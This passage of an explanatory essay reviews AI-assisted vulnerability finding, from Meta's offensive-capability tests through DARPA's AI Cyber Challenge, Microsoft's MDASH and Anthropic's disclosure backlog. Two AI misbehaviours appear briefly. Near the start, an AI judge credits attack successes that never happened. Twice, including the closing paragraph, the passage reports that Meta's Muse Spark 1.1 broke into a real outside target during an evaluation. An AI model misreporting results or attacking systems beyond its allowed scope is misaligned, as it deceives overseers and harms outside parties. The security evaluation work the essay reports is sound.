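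Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". That fairly describes their data, but the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The 31 novices completed about 26 percent of a possible 124 phases in the hour without the model and about 31 percent in the hour with it, and the team acknowledges that it could detect only large effects. Everyone used the model in the second hour, after an hour of practice, which would make the model look better. Some people were also short of time by then, which would make it look worse. The team randomized the order of the two machines but not the order of working with and without the model, so it can't separate the model's effect from those of practice and time pressure.

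Twenty-two of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts said they learned faster or more efficiently with the model, but these answers had almost no correlation with how much faster they actually worked. One expert said that "the AI is as bad as I am" at such machines.

In the autonomous test, a model worked without human help for 100 rounds, issuing commands on a Linux machine equipped with hacking tools, reading the output and deciding what to do next. Its target was a Windows server that the researchers had deliberately left vulnerable, and its instructions listed several leaked passwords, including one that worked. The researchers scored the model on steps typical of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

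The team ran this test 85 times across four models, including 23 runs with Llama 3 405B. The models were good at scanning the network. Llama 3 70B completed more than half of the simplest challenges, and Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes moved data around the network. But every attempt to run an exploit failed, and no model completed any of the challenges that the team classed as high-risk. Other language models graded the runs, and the team found that an AI judge sometimes credited successes that had not happened, so the scores may be too generous.

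Wan and colleagues also repeated the exploit puzzles from April. Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22 or 23 percent (the paper gives both figures). They called this incremental progress rather than a breakthrough. They saw no evidence that any AI system outperformed conventional tools and manual work at finding or exploiting flaws in real programs.

Llama 3 was better at adding flaws than at exploiting them. When the team gave it code-completion prompts chosen to provoke insecure code, about 31 percent of Llama 3 405B's suggestions were insecure, compared with 30 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. These rates don't describe ordinary programming. Still, a tool that writes code quickly with some of the usual mistakes adds to the untested software that had worried Molnar at Microsoft. As a remedy, Meta released Code Shield, which uses static analysis, a fairly traditional technique, to filter code that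 models write. The underlying detector caught 79 percent of the insecure code in a hand-checked sample, and 96 percent of its warnings were correct.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Both teams tested models with very little help. The models got a single prompt and no tools for the puzzles, and a command line but no special planning method for the autonomous attacks. This was a practical way to compare models, but a real attacker or defender would build software around the model so it could work in steps and check its results. Wan and colleagues report that Google researchers had already done this with a system called Naptime, improving results on the April benchmark by up to twenty times.

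Scores can't go above 1, so a model that gained twentyfold must have started at 0.05 or lower, which makes the gain less dramatic than it sounds. But it still seriously weakens the view that models lacked the ability to solve these puzzles. Bhatt and colleagues had themselves observed that language models are relatively weak at mathematical reasoning but can write code to do it for them. A model with a Python interpreter could count the vowels in its answer before submitting it, or write a small search program to find a string that fits. The original scores are best treated as a lower limit on what someone could achieve with the same model.

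The opposite concern is that a model that can handle 100 lines may fail on a real program with millions, where the faulty code is far from where the program crashes. Wan and colleagues considered this a major obstacle because large programs exceeded the amount of text a model could read at once. In the puzzles, the model is also told that there is a flaw to exploit, whereas most code in a real product has none.

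Meta later built AutoPatchBench (Meta, 2025), which tests whether models can repair real flaws rather than exploit them. It contains 136 vulnerabilities that fuzzing had exposed in open-source programs. In a trial on 113 of the easier cases, models produced a patch that compiled and stopped the original crash about 60 percent of the time, but only 5 to 11 percent of cases also passed further fuzzing and a comparison with the developers' own fix. Security experts then examined 73 patches from one model, Llama 4 Maverick. Of these, 44 had survived the extra fuzzing and the experts accepted 5, so counting every patch that stopped the crash would have overstated the model's success more than tenfold.

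In 2025, Deason, Molnar and colleagues also used real material to test models on defensive tasks. They ran malicious programs in an isolated environment, gave models the resulting logs and asked 609 multiple-choice questions about them. The models got 23 to 34 percent right. A question could have up to ten correct options, and a model had to pick all of them and no others. Larger and newer models generally did better, but models trained to reason at length had a smaller advantage than they do in mathematics or programming.

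All these results describe particular models at a particular time, a limit that Wan and colleagues pointed out themselves. The two 2024 papers appeared only three months apart, too short a period to establish a trend. Bhatt and colleagues' expectation that exploitation would improve with general coding ability has held up much better than their scores, which models have since far exceeded. For example, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) cites Meta's disclosure that its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into a real outside target during a security evaluation.

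## AI systems that find and exploit flaws, 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, a year after Meta's testers had seen every autonomous exploit attempt fail, seven AI systems spent about six days searching real programs for flaws without human help. They were competing in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The contest tested much the same idea that Molnar had promoted with Springfield, that machines should search for flaws because too few people can. Molnar appears not to have publicly compared his argument with these newer systems, so the comparison is an inference.

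### Searching without an expert

The organizers planted 63 flaws in open-source projects written in C and Java, and gave each team $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. A system earned points for an input that made a program fail, and more points for a patch that fixed the flaw. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 flaws and patched 43, at a cost of about $152 per task. They found 86 percent of the planted flaws, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, justified the program much as Molnar had justified Springfield, saying that current methods are slow, expensive and dependent on "a limited workforce".

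The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study based on the competition's records, reports 25.

The total of 54 overstates what the language models contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran conventional fuzzers on the same programs and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The AI systems found 22 that the fuzzers had missed, many of them behind compressed data, encoded text or strict file formats, the kind of obstacle whitebox fuzzing was meant to overcome. The fuzzers had an easier job than the contestants, because the researchers ran them only on test programs that could reach a flaw.

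Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won by a wide margin. Its system combined language models with several older techniques, including symbolic execution (Kim, Han and colleagues, *ATLANTIS*, 2025). Team Atlanta was the only finalist that guided its fuzzers with symbolic execution, although such whitebox methods had dominated DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge. Another 2025 team, 42-b3yond-6ug, found 41 flaws without whitebox methods, compared with Team Atlanta's 43. It relied mainly on conventional fuzzing and used language models for supporting jobs such as writing seed inputs.

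Reliability also affected the ranking. The systems that finished second and third both stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied plain fuzzing and simple patching agents would have placed in the top three.

Team Atlanta's *MLLA* describes the part of the winning system that depended most on language models. That part consists of several agents, each a language model with a narrow task and some tools. One agent reads the code to find where outside data enters the program, and another traces where that data can go. A third checks whether an attacker could trigger a suspected flaw. The last agent writes a short program that produces many test inputs, which the fuzzers use as seeds.

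One of its targets was a parser for 3D design files. The program read the design only if the file was a valid compressed archive with a valid table of contents, and random changes usually break an archive. The team credits these agents with finding at least seven flaws that required an understanding of this sort of structure. It can't give an exact number because it had turned off most of its logging to save money.

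In such a system, the proof of a flaw is an input that makes the program fail again when someone else runs it. SAGE produced this proof automatically because it found bugs by making programs crash. A language model first proposes a possible flaw, and its description can be convincing even when the flaw doesn't exist, so the claim needs a separate check.

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, is a harder test for AI than a contest with planted flaws, because finding new vulnerabilities in it means finding what good engineers have overlooked for years. On 27 January 2026 its maintainers announced twelve new vulnerabilities. According to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, by the security firm AISLE, the firm's AI system found all of them. Tomas Mraz, OpenSSL's chief technology officer, confirmed that AISLE had reported all twelve. One was of high severity, one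 moderate and ten low, and three dated from between 1998 and 2000. The Schneier on Security post *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) endorses the work as an example of successful AI security research.

This is the strongest evidence so far for Molnar's claim that machines can do part of an expert's reasoning. AISLE's staff chose the targets and reviewed the reports, but the system did the searching. AISLE does not say how much the search cost or how many suspected flaws turned out to be false. It also concedes that nobody knows how many flaws remain in OpenSSL, so "12 of 12" is its share of the flaws in that release, not of all the flaws in OpenSSL.

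### Microsoft returns to the search

Microsoft, which had closed Molnar's service in 2020, announced a system called MDASH on 12 May 2026. Several members of Team Atlanta had joined the group that built it. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* reports that MDASH helped its researchers find 16 flaws in Windows networking and login code, four of them critical. MDASH began as a private preview for a small number of customers, as Springfield had in 2015.

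MDASH uses more than 100 agents and several different models. Auditor agents read the code and propose flaws, and debater agents then argue for and against each one. The system merges duplicates and, where it can, builds and runs an input that triggers the flaw. One flaw it found in Windows spanned six source files and could let two parts of a program release the same piece of memory. The best evidence that this was a mistake was another place in the same code where a programmer had handled the step correctly. SAGE could not have made that comparison, because it followed one run at a time and did not represent what the programmer intended.

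Microsoft also tested MDASH on a private practice driver with 21 planted flaws, and it found all of them with no false alarms. On old versions of two Windows components, it found 96 percent of 28 known flaws in one and all seven in the other. These tests on past cases are less convincing than the 16 new findings, because Microsoft designed the agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, which may have included the test cases.

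Microsoft's later post *Beyond the benchmark* reports ten more Windows flaws and analyzes where MDASH fails. On CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, MDASH produced a crash in 96.5 percent of cases, counting any crash, not only the intended one. Of the 52 cases it missed, 8 failed because the agents did not spot the flaw, 10 because other agents wrongly dismissed it, and 34 because the system could not build an input that proved it. Microsoft calls proving flaws the main bottleneck and plans to relieve it by connecting MDASH to existing fuzzing projects such as OSS-Fuzz.

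The contest entries and MDASH worked from source code, and OpenSSL's source is public. The results therefore don't show whether such systems can help a buyer that, like Springfield, might have only a vendor's finished program.

### Language models that run fuzzers

Language models can also take over much of the work around fuzzing that Springfield left to its customers, from writing test drivers to sorting crashes. In *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026), CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes fuzzlab, a research system that automates most of this work.

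A campaign starts with a single command and normally runs for ten cycles:

1. Conventional analysis tools and machine-learning models rank the program's functions by how likely they are to contain a security bug.
2. A language model writes test programs for the riskiest functions. If one fails to compile or soon stops reaching new code, the model gets the error details and rewrites it.
3. An ordinary fuzzer runs the test programs, and those that keep reaching new code get more time in the next cycle.
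4. After a crash, the software compares the error trace with earlier ones. The language model then judges whether the fault lies in the library or in the test program, and drafts a report for the library's author.
5. In late cycles, when random changes no longer produce anything new, the language model generates structured inputs designed to reach particular parts of the code.

The last step comes late for the reason the SAGE team gave in 2012, but a language model does the reasoning that a constraint solver did in SAGE. Ordinary Python code controls the main decisions, such as when to call the model and when to stop, because CERT Polska considers a model more reliable within fixed limits.

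Fuzzlab's first campaigns found vulnerabilities in ModSecurity, which filters traffic to websites, and in Oracle's VirtualBox, which runs virtual machines. CERT Polska calls fuzzlab a proof of concept, and two successes don't establish how often it works. But fuzzlab partly addresses Josh Zelonis's objection to Springfield, because the system that finds the crashes also does the first round of sorting.

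### More flaws than people can fix

Molnar's case for finding flaws early depends on someone then fixing them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on how often that happens. It uses its models to search open-source software for flaws, and outside security firms check many of the findings. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the company's count for 22 May 2026 in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, and 97 of them had patches. By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 to 680 projects, and 629 had been patched (Anthropic, 2026).

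The patched share thus doubled from about 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reports without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,460. Maintainers have had little time to fix the flaws in recent reports, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to them without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Duplicates, which had already troubled SAGE's users, are also a problem. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of its totals fell in November after the company discovered that many reported findings were the same bug.

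Most of the findings have not reached a maintainer. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent as real. That rate may not hold for the rest, because the program gives priority to findings that look serious. Anthropic says human review limits the pace of disclosure, and in its May update it named the human capacity to sort, report and patch flaws as the bottleneck. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down and that a serious bug took about two weeks to fix on average.

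PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database and a well-run project, released its 2026 version late. Its yearly release normally arrives between mid-September and mid-October, but PostgreSQL 19 came out on 19 November (PostgreSQL Global Development Group, *PostgreSQL 19 Released!*, 2026). The developers had also removed several large features late in testing. In *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault* (2026), Robert Haas, one of the programmers who can approve changes to the database, blames the number of bugs that people were finding with language models.

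Haas found that changes to the previous year's release, which are mostly repairs, rose from 248 between 8 April and 25 September 2025 to 433 in the same period of 2026. The number of vulnerabilities fixed in the PostgreSQL Global Development Group's updates also rose, from 11 in May 2026 to 28 in August and 52 in November. Haas can't prove that AI caused the increase, but he doubts that his colleagues suddenly became more careless. He writes that language models can draft repairs, but people still have to review them, and "those humans have not gotten any smarter between 2025 and 2026".

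Automatic patching has not removed that work. Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents the contest's planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them. Model fees totaled about $341, and checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks. Of the patches that passed every automatic test, the reviewers rejected 38 percent from one agent and 46 percent from the other. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without repairing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Both agents used a model from February 2025, so newer models may do better.

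Poor reports add to maintainers' workload. The maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, ended its reward scheme for bug reports in January 2026. By his figures, given in AISLE's post, about 20 percent of submissions in 2025 were worthless AI output and only 5 percent described real vulnerabilities. He also credited AI tools, including AISLE's, with reports that led to several hundred fixes. In July curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports to give its maintainers a rest, which delayed its next release by some weeks, according to 李's article on the Chinese technology site IT168, *PostgreSQL 19 延期发布背后的开源协作新常态* (2026).

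In terms of the stopping rule in *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, AI has greatly reduced the cost of finding the next bug, so for many projects most of the cost is now in handling it. Finding more flaws still makes software safer when someone repairs them, and PostgreSQL's users are better off without the 91 vulnerabilities that those three updates removed. But the shortage of experts that Molnar wanted to relieve is now partly a shortage of people to repair flaws. In open-source projects, that work often falls to a few volunteers who didn't request the search.

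### Who gets there first

Many organizations that build these systems support Peter Lee's 2016 claim that defenders finally had an advantage. Winchell expects DARPA's contest to give defenders "a much-needed edge". In its second post on MDASH, Microsoft describes two clocks, one for the defender looking for a flaw and one for the attacker, and says they have always favored the attacker but now favor the defender. AISLE also believes that defense gains more, though it admits that nobody knows yet.

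Their best argument is that defenders can search for flaws before release. AISLE found several flaws in OpenSSL's development code that the maintainers fixed before they reached any user, and people using language models found many of PostgreSQL 19's bugs during testing. A vendor also has the source code, the tools to build and test the program, and the right to change it. Having the source matters most for closed software such as Windows, because outside attackers normally can't read it. For open-source software, both sides can run the same models on the same code.

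The argument that attackers have the advantage starts from the fact that they need only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, by a Microsoft analyst, had already argued that well-funded attackers would keep searching after vendors stopped. An anonymous commenter on Haas's post argued more simply that PostgreSQL has to become more robust because attackers have language models too.

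Two people can also find the same flaw independently. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits one of AISLE's twelve findings to both AISLE and Hamza, a researcher at Metadust who reported it 33 days after AISLE did. In DARPA's contest, maintainers found and patched one of the unplanted flaws while the contestants were finding it. An attacker could also independently find a flaw that is waiting in a maintainer's queue, so a long backlog is dangerous even if everyone keeps its contents secret.

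Publishing a fix creates a further risk, because attackers can tell from the patch roughly where the flaw was, and many users install updates late. Anthropic notes that users may not have installed the patches for the flaws it counts as patched. The CyberGym results suggest that AI makes the time before users update more dangerous. The test gives a system the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, much as a public notice does for open-source software. MDASH could usually produce a crash with this information, though a crash is still a long way from a working attack.

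The most useful evidence would be the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack on it, before and after these systems appeared. Anthropic's dashboard tracks reports and patches but not attacks. Single cases are a poor substitute, because attackers could strike before a patch existed even without language models, as they did with the animated-cursor flaw in 2007.

AISLE's optimism depends on its view that discovery was always the hard part and that repair "scales more easily". That may be true for a company like Microsoft, which has paid engineers and a monthly update that reaches its users. Anthropic's figures and Haas's account suggest the opposite for open-source projects. An advantage in finding flaws helps those projects only if they can also review and repair the flaws and distribute the fixes faster than attackers can use the same tools.

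In his case for Springfield, Molnar treated attackers as people outside the system. He did not discuss whether the tool being tested might become an attacker, as Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did when it broke into a real outside target during a security evaluation.
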